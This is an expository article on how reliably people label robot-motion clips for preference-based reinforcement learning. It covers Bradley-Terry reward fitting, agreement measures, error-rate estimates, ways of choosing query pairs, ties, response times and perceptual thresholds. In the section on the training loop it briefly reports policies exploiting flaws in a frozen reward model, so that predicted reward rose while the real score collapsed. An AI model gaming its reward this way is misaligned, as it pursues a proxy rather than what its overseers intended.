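# How reliably humans judge which robot motion is better

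## How comparing clips gives a robot its reward

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot from people's judgments of how it moves. A labeller watches two clips, short videos of the robot moving, and says which is better. A program fits a reward model to some hundreds of these answers. The model is a function that gives each moment of behaviour a number, the reward. The robot then practises, usually in a simulator, while a training algorithm adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to earn as much reward as possible. In the basic form of the method, the robot has no other information about its task, so if labellers misjudge the clips often enough or in the same direction, it can learn to move in a way that nobody wanted.

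### Why engineers do not simply write the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward must be a formula based on the robot's sensor readings, and it is hard to write one that measures how well an egg is scrambled. An engineer can write a simple formula that roughly fits, but the robot will often score well on it without doing what the engineer intended.

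People can easily recognise walking, but it is hard to specify in a reward function. According to Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, reward functions for humanoid robots have often had 20 or more terms, for speed, posture, joint angles, foot placement and so on. Each term needs a weight, and so many weights are difficult to tune. Seo and colleagues trained two humanoid robots to walk over rough ground with fewer than ten terms, so the long lists are not always necessary. But they only wanted the robots to stay up and follow speed commands, and did not try to prescribe a style. Even so, somebody had to think of penalising crossed feet and abrupt changes in the robot's commands.

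The difficulty grows when quality is a matter of degree. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Peel with a Knife*, trained a real robot arm to peel cucumbers, apples and potatoes. The thickness of a peel has a clear geometric definition, but its smoothness and continuity depend much more on the observer's judgment, and observers weigh them differently. Lin and colleagues had one expert score the peels by a fixed rubric, which avoids disagreement between labellers.

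People can also show the robot what to do. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, argues that people's demonstrations are often poor because steering a robot with many joints by remote control is hard. Comparing clips is easier, since a person only has to recognise the better movement. But a choice between two clips gives at most one bit of information, whereas a demonstration shows what the person would do at every step.

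### The training loop

Researchers had already tried learning from comparisons, mostly on smaller problems, when Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind made it work in 2017 with neural networks on simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom.

The loop starts with a random policy, which moves the simulated robot and produces long recordings. A program cuts clips from the recordings and sends them in pairs to a labeller. The labeller answers, the program refits the reward model to the answers collected so far, and the policy trains on the updated reward. The robot now moves a little differently, so the next pairs show behaviour that the labeller has not seen. These steps run in parallel, so the robot does not stop to wait for an answer.

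For the simulated robots, Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of the comparisons from the initial random policy and asked for comparisons less often as training went on. To choose the pairs, they trained three reward models on different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept those on which the models' predictions differed most. This method was crude, and on some tasks it gave worse results than picking pairs at random.

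Drawing new pairs throughout training mattered more. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning, the reward model captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the policy sometimes learned not to lose points but never learned to score, so it played endless rallies. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, saw a similar problem when they froze a finished reward model and trained a new policy on it. In three of nine games, the policy exploited flaws in the reward model, and the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. If labelling continues during training, a labeller who sees such behaviour can rate it worse. Both results come from video games, and in the Pong experiment a program supplied the labels.

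### From answers to numbers

A labeller only says "left" or "right", and the program has to turn that into a number for every moment. It does so through an assumption about how people choose. Write R_A for the return of clip A, meaning the sum of the rewards that the reward model gives to its moments, and R_B for the return of clip B. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, then gives the probability that the labeller prefers A:

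P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

When two clips have equal returns, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one clip's return is higher by 1, its chance rises to 73%, and if it is higher by 3, to 95%. Chess rating systems use the difference between two players' ratings in the same way to predict who will win.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until these probabilities match the real answers as well as possible. The measure of mismatch is the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

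loss = −[m_A · ln P(A over B) + m_B · ln P(B over A)]

Here m_A is 1 and m_B is 0 if the labeller chose A, m_A is 0 and m_B is 1 if the labeller chose B, and both are one half if the labeller called the clips equal. The program adds up the loss over all pairs and adjusts the reward model to reduce the total.

Suppose each clip has 15 moments. In clip A a walking robot moves steadily, and the current reward model scores every moment 0.2, so R_A is 3.0. In clip B the robot moves faster for ten moments, with a reward of 0.3 each, then stumbles for five, with a reward of −0.2 each, so R_B is 2.0. The difference of 1.0 gives a predicted probability of 0.73 that the labeller prefers A. If the labeller chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. If the labeller chooses "equal", the loss is the average of the two, about 0.81.

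The loss also determines how strongly each answer pushes the reward model to change. The strength of the push is the gap between the predicted probability and the answer. If the model gave A a probability of 0.73, an answer of A pushes it towards a larger lead for A with a strength of 0.27, while an answer of B pushes it the other way with a strength of 0.73. The unexpected answer therefore counts for nearly three times as much as the expected one, whether it corrects the reward model or the labeller chose it by accident. Christiano and colleagues reduced this effect by assuming a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random.

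A single answer doesn't identify the stumble as the reason. The labeller judged the whole clip, and the formula contains only the sums, so the reward model can learn which moments were bad only by fitting many pairs at once. The formula also doesn't determine the reward's zero point, since adding the same amount to both returns doesn't change the result. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the learned rewards to a fixed average and spread.

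### The first results with human labellers

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Most of the labellers were contractors who did not know the tasks or the algorithm. They saw clips of 1 to 2 seconds, a length the researchers had chosen by trial, and took 3 to 5 seconds on average to answer. A simulated robot task used 700 human labels, which would take an hour or less at that pace. Instead of choosing a clip, the labeller could answer "tie", which the program recorded as an even split, or "can't tell", which made it drop the pair.

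The researchers told the contractors what to look for in each clip. For the two-legged Walker, the first criterion was whether the centre of the robot moved to the right, and its height was the tiebreaker. For the four-legged Ant, standing upright came first and speed second. The labels therefore measure how well people can see and apply a stated rule in a second or two of video, which is a narrower skill than judging what good walking looks like. The researchers did the labelling themselves for more open-ended goals. They used 900 answers, given in under an hour, to train the one-legged Hopper to do backflips, for which they saw no obvious way to write a reward.

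Christiano and colleagues found it much easier for people to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores, especially on the robot tasks, but they reported this as their experience, without figures. They did measure how well the learning algorithm learns from each kind of answer, using a synthetic labeller, which is a program that answers from a known reward. On the simulated robot tasks, fitting the reward model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to the exact return of each clip, probably because returns vary so widely in size that they are hard to predict. In the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

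They also measured the effect of human error by comparing people with a synthetic labeller, which always preferred the clip with the higher reference reward (the benchmark task's hand-written reward). To get the same result, people had to answer as many questions as the synthetic labeller on some tasks and up to about twice as many on others. On Ant, though, human labels did clearly better. The reference reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but the labellers' firm preference for upright clips seems to have guided the robot's learning better.

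This evidence is encouraging but thin. Each result with human labels came from a single training run, while those with synthetic labels were averaged over five, and one of the researchers did the labelling for two of the eight robot tasks. In the Atari games, human labels often worked only about as well as a set of synthetic labels 40% smaller. Christiano and colleagues could not say whether this was because of mistakes, disagreement between contractors or the uneven pace at which the labels arrived. The results also show only how well the trained robots performed, not how often the human labels were wrong, and a robot may perform well despite many wrong answers if the mistakes cancel out.

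### Comparisons on robots in 2025 and 2026

People now compare real robots as well as simulated ones, often to rank finished policies. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities ran 612 comparisons on real robot arms without knowing which policy was which, and decided for themselves what counted as better. *RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gathered 5,699 such comparisons across four kinds of robot, though its main ranking is based on whether each robot completed its task. People also use comparisons to check training data. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten participants compared clips of successful runs to judge which of two methods produced better demonstrations.

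Researchers still train robots on comparisons and still use the Bradley-Terry loss. Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026), in *CHOP*, collected more than 1.1 million comparisons for robot navigation and used them to improve obstacle avoidance on a real four-legged robot. Their labellers compared possible paths drawn on a single camera image, so the labels concern where a robot should go and reveal little about how people judge motion. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trained a real arm on tasks such as folding shorts and moving toast to a plate. They doubt that "which is better overall?" is a good question, because one run may move the toast with the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula and drops it. When labellers compared whole runs separately on speed, care, hygiene and whatever else they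 thought mattered, the robot did 38 percentage points better on the real tasks than with the next best method.

The original loop is harder to run on real robots. With exoskeletons and other assistive devices in mind, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* that it keeps users involved throughout training and may expose them, or the hardware, to unsafe early behaviour. Their method, so far tested in simulation, learns from labels that people give in advance. That is safer, but people can no longer mark down a loophole when the robot finds one, so the first labels have to be better.

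Many projects no longer have a person make every judgment. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and describes a shift from human judges to learned or simulated ones. Many of the learned judges are still trained on human verdicts, so they can repeat a human mistake across far more recordings than any person would watch.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

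Retest consistency is how often a labeller gives the same answer when shown the same pair of clips again. It reveals slips and indecision but not a fixed bias, since a labeller who always prefers the faster robot, even when it is about to fall, will be perfectly consistent.

Inter-rater agreement is how often different labellers give the same answer. The raw percentage flatters them, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time. Researchers therefore often report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and works with any number of labellers:

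kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of labeller pairings that gave the same answer, averaged over the clip pairs. Chance agreement is the sum of the squares of each option's overall share of the answers. A kappa of 1 means full agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa can be low even when every clip pair has a clear majority. Suppose five labellers split four to one on every clip pair, with "left" and "right" equally common overall. Six of the ten possible labeller pairings agree, so observed agreement is 0.6. Chance agreement is 0.5, which gives a kappa of only 0.2.

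Agreement with a reference reward is how often a labeller prefers the clip with the higher return under the benchmark's own formula. It is easy to compute in simulation, but it can be low even when labellers make no mistakes. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks subtract points for large torques, the turning forces at the joints. If a robot runs equally far in two clips and its motion looks the same, the run with smaller torques gets the higher reference reward. A careful labeller answers "tie", which is correct given what the video shows, but the answer counts as a disagreement with the reference. Christiano and colleagues removed the torque penalty from their tasks for this reason.

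Labels can also differ from the reference because the labeller has a different aim from the one the reference measures. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, Ibarz and colleagues found that their human labeller penalised the character's death, while the game's score does not. They treat this mismatch and mislabelling as separate causes of poor results. The other two measures, retest consistency and inter-rater agreement, help to distinguish these causes, since random slips lower both and a difference in aims that all the labellers share lowers neither. But systematic errors, which many labellers make in the same direction, also leave both measures high.

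## How often the judgments agree, and what happens when clips look alike

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) made one of the most detailed measurements of how people label robot clips in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They recruited 2,033 people in 46 countries to train a simulated two-legged walker to stand, walk and run, and collected about 280,000 answers. For each pair of clips, fifty people read a description of the task and then chose the first clip, the second clip, "equal" or "cannot tell". The researchers used the most common answer as the label, but dropped the pair if that answer was "cannot tell".

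The crowd labelled 200 pairs in each of ten rounds, and the reward model learned from 100 of them. The last round came after 190,000 steps of training, and the walker then trained without new labels until step 500,000. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same walker on answers from a synthetic labeller that followed the reference reward without error, and directly on the reference reward.

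Before the first round the walker had no information about its task, so its movements were the same whether the task was standing, walking or running. People therefore judged the same 200 pairs of clips for each task. Their labels matched the synthetic ones on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running.

These figures don't translate directly into error rates. The crowd often called ties, while the synthetic labeller never did in this round, and each of those ties counts as a mismatch. Each label also combines the verdicts of 50 people, which removes most random mistakes. If each person independently had a 60% chance of choosing the right clip, a majority of 50 would be right about 90% of the time. The mismatches therefore probably come from ties, pairs on which everybody was guessing, and cases where most of the crowd wanted something the reference reward does not measure.

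In the first round, agreement between individuals was close to chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1. By the last round, kappa had risen to 0.45, which is conventionally considered moderate agreement.

Metcalf and colleagues then measured how well the trained walkers performed. They divided each policy's return under the reference reward by the return of the policy trained directly on that reward, so a score of 1 means that training on the labels worked as well as training on the reference reward.

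| | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round only, human labels | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round only, synthetic labels | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Average up to step 190,000, human labels | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Average up to step 190,000, synthetic labels | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Average from step 190,000 to 500,000, human labels | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Average from step 190,000 to 500,000, synthetic labels | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

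The first two rows are the fairest comparison, because the people and the program judged identical pairs. Human labels gave the better policy on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the ties, because when a robot flails equally badly in two clips, "equal" is a more useful answer than a firm preference for the clip with the slightly higher return. Over the full runs, the two kinds of label did about equally well until the last round. After that, the walkers with synthetic labels did better, especially at standing.

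### Why higher agreement did not make the labels more useful

People agreed most in the final rounds, just before the policies trained on their labels fell behind. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that labelling becomes harder as the robot approaches the target behaviour, because both clips then look good. But to explain the rise in kappa, they suggest that labelling becomes easier, because more pairs contain one clip that is clearly better.

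For walking and running, ties became more common again partway through training, and in the last round they were about as common as preferences. The late rounds may have included both obvious pairs, which raise kappa, and pairs of decent gaits that people could not rank, although the reference reward could. At that stage, the walker had the most to learn from the pairs people could not rank.

The standing task does not fit this account. Ties became steadily rarer, and by the eighth round people agreed strongly on most pairs. Yet over all of training, the labels for standing matched the reference less often than those for the other two tasks, and the final performance gap was the largest of the three. When people agree with each other but not with the formula, the most likely reason is that they share a different idea of the task. For instance, they may have accepted any stable posture on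 two feet while the formula rewarded a more exact one, though Metcalf and colleagues did not test this.

The walking task shows how such a difference can arise. The gait that people trained as a "walk" was a run, with both feet off the ground at one point. Metcalf and colleagues took their instructions for walking from Christiano and colleagues, whose criteria for this robot were movement to the right and then height. A run meets those criteria at least as well as a walk does, so the labellers may have followed the instructions perfectly. In the gait trained as a "run", it is hard to tell whether both feet ever leave the ground together, so it may even be a walk.

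A reward model may not learn most from the pairs on which people agree most. Using the first round's labels, Metcalf and colleagues trained reward models on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement, on 100 random pairs and on the 100 with the lowest. The scores, in that order, were 0.55, 0.66 and 0.44 for standing, and 0.56, 0.87 and 0.49 for walking. The high-agreement pairs came out ahead only for running, at 1.08 against 1.01 and 0.87, and that lead was within the variation between runs. Only 173 pairs were usable, so the highest- and lowest-agreement sets shared 27 pairs, which weakens the comparison. Still, the results suggest that dropping the most contested pairs helps, but keeping only the least contested ones hurts. People agree most easily on obvious differences, and a reward model trained only on those may learn little about the rest.

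All these comparisons use the reference reward to score policies, so a policy that does what the crowd wanted still gets a low score if the formula does not reward that behavior. The gap after step 190,000 could therefore mean either that people failed to see what still needed improving or that they saw it and did not care.

### From consistency to an error rate

Retest consistency can be used to estimate slips separately from differences of opinion. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) found a retest consistency of 0.79 for clips of a simulated arm picking up and placing objects. A simple calculation turns this into an error rate.

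Suppose a labeller has a settled preference for every pair, but each time has a probability p of giving the opposite answer by mistake. The two answers to a repeated pair are the same if both are correct, which has probability (1 − p)², or if both are mistaken, which has probability p². So

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.79

which simplifies to 2p² − 2p + 0.21 = 0 and gives p ≈ 0.12. The labeller goes against their own preference on about one answer in eight.

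The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that mistakes are independent, and that labellers do not remember their first answers. Memory would make labellers look more reliable than they are. If they recalled and repeated their earlier answer on 20% of the pairs, the same 0.79 would imply an error rate of about 16% on fresh judgments. A "tie" button would make them look less reliable than they are, since a labeller who wavers between "tie" and "left" looks inconsistent without ever choosing the worse clip.

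The calculation also assumes that every pair is equally hard. Suppose instead that the labeller never errs on 58% of the pairs and guesses at random on the other 42%. Retest consistency is still 0.58 + 0.21 = 0.79, but now 21% of the answers are wrong. If people do at least as well as chance on every pair, the true error rate lies between 12% and 21%, so the formula's 12% is the most favourable estimate.

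The same formula predicts how often two people should agree. If they shared every preference and each slipped 12% of the time, they would agree on 79% of pairs, which is a kappa of 0.58 when "left" and "right" are equally common. The crowd in the walker experiment had a kappa of 0.1 at first and 0.45 at the end. The comparison is rough because the tasks and answer options differed, but slips at that rate would not explain so much disagreement. Some of it probably came from people who wanted different things or had no preference.

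Agreement can be higher when the clips show whole attempts at a task. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked three people to compare videos of simulated robot arms handling objects, without allowing ties. In the two sets of 200 pairs, all three chose the same video 78.5% and 80.0% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. If the three had the same preferences and erred independently, each would have erred on about 7% or 8% of pairs. This estimate excludes mistakes all three shared.

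People agree even more often when judging whether the robot succeeded. In *PROVE* (2026), two annotators independently judged 1,000 recordings of a simulated mobile robot using a fixed rubric for task completion, and they gave the same verdict on 95.4% of them. Experts can also score quality consistently. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts rated recordings of robots at work from 1 to 10, and the reliability of a single expert's score was 0.88, where 1 is perfect. But the experts knew whether each attempt had succeeded, and any set that ranges from failures to clean successes is easy to rank roughly.

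People agree less when the question is about style. In a test in *AlignDiff* (2023), three annotators compared 100 pairs of videos of a simulated walker. They agreed less on which video showed more humanlike movement than on other attributes, probably because each had a different idea of what "human" meant.

Evaluators consider both outcome and style. Atreya and colleagues had evaluators compare policies on real robot arms and also score partial success. In 11% of the comparisons, the preference did not follow the scores. Sometimes both robots had done equally well, and the evaluator preferred the one that moved more decisively or needed fewer corrections. Checking against task success would leave such a preference unexplained, even though the evaluator had a good reason for it.

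### Labels that contradict the reference more often than not

The Adroit pen tasks, in which a simulated robot hand turns a pen to a target orientation, are a more extreme case. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) checked existing human labels for two sets of pen recordings against the reference reward. The labels contradicted the reward on 60% of pairs in one set and 55% in the other.

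Yang and colleagues describe these labels as exceptionally noisy, but random noise cannot produce a disagreement rate above 50%. A labeller who sees no difference between the clips and guesses will contradict the reference 50% of the time, and one who sees a slight difference will do so less often. To reach 60%, labellers must deliberately prefer the lower-return clip at least some of the time. For example, they might guess on 80% of the pairs and consistently choose the lower-return clip on the other 20%. Reversing every label in that set would make 60% of them agree with the reference.

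Chance can still affect the result in a small sample. If 100 labels were decided by coin toss, 60 or more would be wrong about 3% of the time, and 55 or more about 18% of the time. The figure of 55% would therefore be weak evidence by itself unless there were many labels.

The most likely explanation is that the labellers judged the clips by something other than summed reward. Suppose the pen starts far from its target in one clip and ends up aligned with it, while in the other it is nearly aligned throughout and slips a little at the end. The second clip has the higher summed reward, but a person may well prefer the first because the hand did something useful. A grid-world experiment in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) supports this explanation. People's preferences in that experiment depended on where a clip began and ended as well as on its summed reward.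 It is also possible that somebody mixed up left and right when storing the data.

Different labellers may also have used different criteria. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) raises this possibility for another crowd-sourced set of labels on simulated tasks. If half the labellers prefer speed and half prefer care, a single reward model fitted to all their labels may represent neither preference.

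The robot hand still learned from the labels, but this is weak evidence of their quality. Policies trained on them by Yang and colleagues' method scored 70 and 89 on the two pen tasks, against 76 and 75 for a rival method. The pen recordings belong to D4RL, a public collection of robot data on which a policy can perform well even with a wrong reward, because training keeps it close to the recorded behaviour. Yang and colleagues ran most of their tests elsewhere for that reason, and for the pen tasks they also trained the policy partly to copy the recorded actions. When they reversed labels at random on tasks with simulated four-legged robots, every method performed worse as the share of reversed labels neared 50%.

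### Errors grow as clips become alike

Some pairs are much harder to judge than others, which a single error rate doesn't show. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) found that labels contradicted the reference reward more often when the difference in return between two clips was smaller. Labellers compared pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots, with 60 pairs for each size of difference. Their instructions closely matched the reference reward. For the running "cheetah", for example, they had to choose the faster robot, or the one that had travelled further if the speeds were similar.

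The labellers were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks and presumably what they expected to find. People unfamiliar with the tasks would probably have made more errors. Each accuracy figure is based on 60 answers and is uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way, so the experiment is better evidence for the trend than for the exact shape of the curve.

In a later experiment, some of the same researchers let labellers skip a pair if they could not tell which clip was better (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *CLARIFY*). They tested the walker and two simulated arm tasks, turning a dial and hammering a nail. When the difference in return was smaller, people skipped more pairs but also made more mistakes on the pairs they answered, so they did not reliably recognise when they could not tell.

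The Bradley-Terry model predicts errors on nearly equal clips, since its answers approach a coin toss as two returns become equal. Individually, these are the least harmful errors, because swapping two such clips barely misstates their value. They become a problem when a large share of the questions compare nearly equal clips, and a common way of choosing questions makes that more likely.

### Why disagreement between reward models picks hard pairs

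A labeller's time is expensive, so programs try to select only pairs of clips whose labels will improve the reward model. Many, including those of Christiano and colleagues and later Metcalf and colleagues, pick the pairs on which several reward models' predictions differ most, since labelling a pair on which they all agree seems wasteful. But Mu and colleagues proved in *S-EPOA* that, under simple assumptions, this method favours clips with nearly equal returns.

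If reward models estimate the returns of two clips with random errors of the same typical size for every clip, their estimates of the difference in returns will vary around the true difference. Each model converts its estimated difference into a probability that the labeller will prefer the first clip, using the logistic function of the Bradley-Terry model. That function is steep where the difference is near zero and almost flat where it is large in either direction, so the same spread in the estimates produces a wider spread of probabilities for clips with similar returns than for clips with very different returns.

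Suppose the estimated differences in return are typically within 1 of the true value. If the two clips are equally good, one model may estimate a difference of −1 and another +1, which become probabilities of 27% and 73%. If the true difference is 4, the same errors give estimates of 3 and 5, which become 95% and 99%. The estimates are 2 apart in both cases, but the probabilities differ by 46 percentage points in the first and only 4 in the second. A program that looks for the largest disagreement between predicted probabilities will choose the first pair.

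Mu and colleagues derive the general result by an approximation. The variance of the predicted probabilities is roughly μ(1 − μ) times a constant, where μ is the average prediction. This product is largest when μ is one half, which happens when Δ is zero, and shrinks steadily as Δ grows.

The proof assumes that the models' predictions are equally uncertain for every clip. In practice, the predictions may be much less certain for movements that are rare in the training data, and could then conflict strongly for two clips that any person would find easy to compare. The proof also concerns clips of equal value, which need not look alike. For example, a slow, steady walk and a fast walk with a stumble can have the same return. A labeller sees the difference at once but has to decide how bad the stumble is, and that judgment is useful even if it varies.

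Even so, the selected pairs seem to be hard for people. In *CLARIFY*, labellers answered or skipped 100 questions per training run on the simulated walker. When the program chose pairs by disagreement, they answered 53% of the questions, and 67% of those answers matched the reference. When it chose pairs that should be easy to tell apart, they answered 63%, and 87% matched. Per 100 questions, the first method yields about 36 right answers and 18 wrong ones, and the second about 55 right and 8 wrong. The trained walkers had an average return of 266 with the first method and 421 with the second. The figures are averages of only three runs per method, but the gap in accuracy is large.

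### Asking questions that people can answer

An obvious solution is to choose pairs that look different. In *S-EPOA*, the robot first learns a range of distinct skills without any reward, and the program then favours pairs of clips from skills with different expected returns. It still uses the models' disagreement as a second criterion, and multiplies the two so that a pair needs some of each to score well. In a small test with 20 labels per run, people's answers matched the reference more often on these pairs than on pairs chosen by three other methods.

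The program in *CLARIFY* learns from the labellers' skips. It places every clip on a kind of map, moving two clips apart if people could tell which was better and together if people skipped the pair. It then chooses new pairs mainly at distances where people have often given clear answers.

Asking only the easiest questions does not work, however. Mu and colleagues tried selecting only the pairs most likely to be clear, with a synthetic labeller that skipped close pairs. Success at turning a dial fell from 78% to 61%, and at sweeping an object into a hole from 68% to 49%. They think the chosen pairs had become too similar to one another. Metcalf and colleagues similarly found that the walker learned less from pairs with high agreement than from random pairs.

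Selecting questions by disagreement can also help. In simulations with the same kind of synthetic labeller, only 16% of the questions this method chose about the walker had clear answers, compared with 36% for a simpler method. Yet it trained the better walker, with a return of 646 against 323. The methods differed in other ways too, but the few answers it obtained seem to have been valuable. Hard questions are less of a problem if the labeller skips them rather than guessing, and real labellers do some of both.

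Questions can be both easy and informative if the program has better clips to choose from. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) generates each path by assuming the person has certain preferences and finding the best route under them. Two paths based on different preferences each make sense, so the choice between them reveals what the person cares about. The program also changes the surroundings, for instance by turning grass into gravel, to bring out the difference.

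In one study, 25 people rated how easy it was to choose between the paths on a scale from 1 to 7. The median was 6.0 for these questions, against 5.0 and 4.5 for two other methods. The learned rewards were also closer to the intended ones. For a delivery robot, the median correlation was 0.78, compared with 0.38 and 0.57 for the other methods. But the participants saw the paths as arrows on a simulated scene and had instructions about which surfaces to avoid. Because they did not have to notice anything in a moving picture, the result concerns the choice of questions more than how people perceive motion.

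### Letting people say "about equal"

Another approach is to accept that in some pairs neither clip is better. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of training, allows a tie or a refusal to compare, the same two extra answers that Christiano and colleagues offered.

If labellers have to choose between two equally good clips, about half will choose each, so over many answers the effect on the reward model is the same as that of a tie. But a project with a few hundred labels may have only one answer for each pair. That answer trains the model to predict a higher return for whichever clip the labeller happened to choose, while a single tie label trains it to predict equal returns. Skipping the pair avoids this random error but loses the information that the clips were equally good.

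*RobotArena ∞* (2025) lets people call a tie when they compare two simulated robot runs. It also asks for a written reason, and reports that this made the labels more accurate. For their human labels, *PAWS* (2026) and Wang and colleagues required people to choose one of two robot videos. It is less certain whether a tie option improves the trained robot. The first round of the walker experiment is the best evidence that it does, but the human labels there differed from the synthetic ones in ways other than ties. A direct test would have the same people label the same clips with and without a tie option. People may also call ties to avoid effort. Building ties into the probability model is a separate problem.

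### Using the time people take to answer

A program can also record how long each answer takes. People tend to answer quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the two are close, so response times can indicate how strong a preference is, which the choice alone does not show. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out that response times cost almost nothing to collect and that recording them does not disturb the labeller.

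The usual way to use decision time comes from cognitive psychology. In the EZ-diffusion model, evidence builds up in the labeller's mind at an average speed v, with random fluctuations, until it reaches one of two limits, each at a distance a from the starting point and each representing one answer. The more the options differ, the larger v is. If a choice of the first option counts as +1 and a choice of the second as −1, the average choice is tanh(av) and the average decision time is (a/v) · tanh(av). Dividing the average choice by the average decision time gives v/a, which directly measures how strong the preference is.

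Decision times are most useful when the choices themselves provide little information. Suppose a is 1, and v is 2 for one pair and 4 for another. The labeller chooses the better option 98% of the time in the first case and almost 100% in the second, so it would take many answers to tell from choices alone which preference is stronger. The average decision time, however, falls by nearly half, from 0.48 to 0.25. When the options are equal, it rises to 1. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) applied this idea to preference learning, and the 2025 paper reports that this approach needed substantially less data than learning from choices alone.

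Both papers treat preference learning in general. Answer times are harder to interpret for robot clips, because a labeller can't react to a stumble before it appears on the screen. An answer after four seconds may mean that the labeller was torn, that the stumble came in the third second, or that the labeller replayed the clip or looked away. To use answer times for robot motion, a program would at least have to start the clock when the difference between the two clips becomes visible, and that moment may be hard to identify in the pairs that look most alike.

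## What people can see of a robot's speed, smoothness and force

Some differences between two clips are too small for anyone to see. Vision scientists have measured these limits for decades, mostly with moving dots or stripes on a screen. Their measurements indicate which questions about a robot's movement a labeller could only answer by guessing. They can't be used to predict what a labeller will notice, because people also overlook things that are plainly visible.

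### How researchers measure the limits

The standard method is the two-alternative forced-choice test. An observer sees two displays, side by side or one after the other, and says, for instance, which one moves faster or which one changes speed. Observers must choose even when they see no difference, so a cautious person doesn't come out as less perceptive than a bold one. If the difference is invisible, they are right 50% of the time, and this share rises gradually towards 100% as the difference grows. The threshold is the difference at which observers reach a fixed score, often 75%.

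Researchers usually divide the threshold by the quantity itself, which gives the Weber fraction:

Weber fraction = threshold difference / reference value

Vision scientists give speeds in degrees of visual angle per second, because the relevant speed is how fast the image moves across the eye. A thumb at arm's length is about two degrees wide. If people can only just tell a pattern moving at 10 degrees per second from one moving at 10.5, the Weber fraction is 0.5/10, or 5%.

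Below the threshold, people still do a little better than chance. Many labels together can therefore reveal a difference that each labeller hardly sees.

### Speed

Mueller and Timney (2016), in *Visual Acceleration Perception for Simple and Complex Motion Patterns*, cite Weber fractions of 4 to 7% for speed over a wide range of laboratory displays. Most such experiments tested a few highly practised observers, and people with less practice do much worse. Manning, Thomas and Braddick (2018), in *Can speed be judged independent of direction?*, showed 30 adults two patches of moving dots side by side for 0.3 seconds. The average Weber fraction was 29% when both patches moved upwards and 35% when one moved at right angles to the other. The researchers set the threshold at 84% correct. At the more usual 75%, the figures would be about 20% and 24%.

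The short display is probably part of the reason. Danilova, Takahashi and Mollon (2020, *How does the human visual system compare the speeds*) showed 19 people two moving patches for 0.18 seconds, too briefly to look from one to the other. One patch had to move about 1.4 times as fast as the other for people to be right 79% of the time. A labeller has a second or two and may be able to replay the clip, so the smallest speed difference they can reliably see in robot clips is probably between these results and those of practised observers. Placing two clips side by side should do little harm in itself, since Danilova and colleagues found that five trained observers compared patches 10 degrees apart about as well as patches that touched.

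When a robot arm moves steadily at 0.50 metres per second in one clip and 0.52 in another, the 4% difference is near the limit of what practised observers can detect. If their threshold is between 4 and 7%, they will pick the faster arm 65 to 75% of the time. People like those in Manning and colleagues' experiment would pick it only about 55% of the time, so about 45 of every 100 labels would mark the slower arm as faster.

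Labellers may do better by comparing how far the arms have moved than by judging their speed. After two seconds, the faster arm has moved 1.04 metres and the slower one 1.00, and a 4-centimetre gap may be easy to see against a mark on the table. Lee, Ales and Harris (2019), in *Speed change discrimination for motion in depth*, point out that observers in speed experiments can often use distance or duration instead. Distance is harder to judge when the camera follows a walking robot, unless the ground has visible markings.

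### Speeding up and slowing down

People are much worse at seeing that something changes speed. Mueller and Timney cite an experiment in which the initial and final speeds had to differ by at least 25% before observers could detect the acceleration, and other experiments found higher thresholds. In their own test, seven observers, one of them a researcher, watched two patterns of dots for 0.75 seconds each. One pattern moved steadily at 10 degrees per second, and the other sped up or slowed down around the same average. For sideways motion, the threshold was an acceleration of a little over 5 degrees per second squared, which changes the speed by about 4 degrees per second over 0.75 seconds, or roughly 40% of the average. When the dots streamed outwards from the centre or inwards towards it, the threshold was between 26 and 30%.

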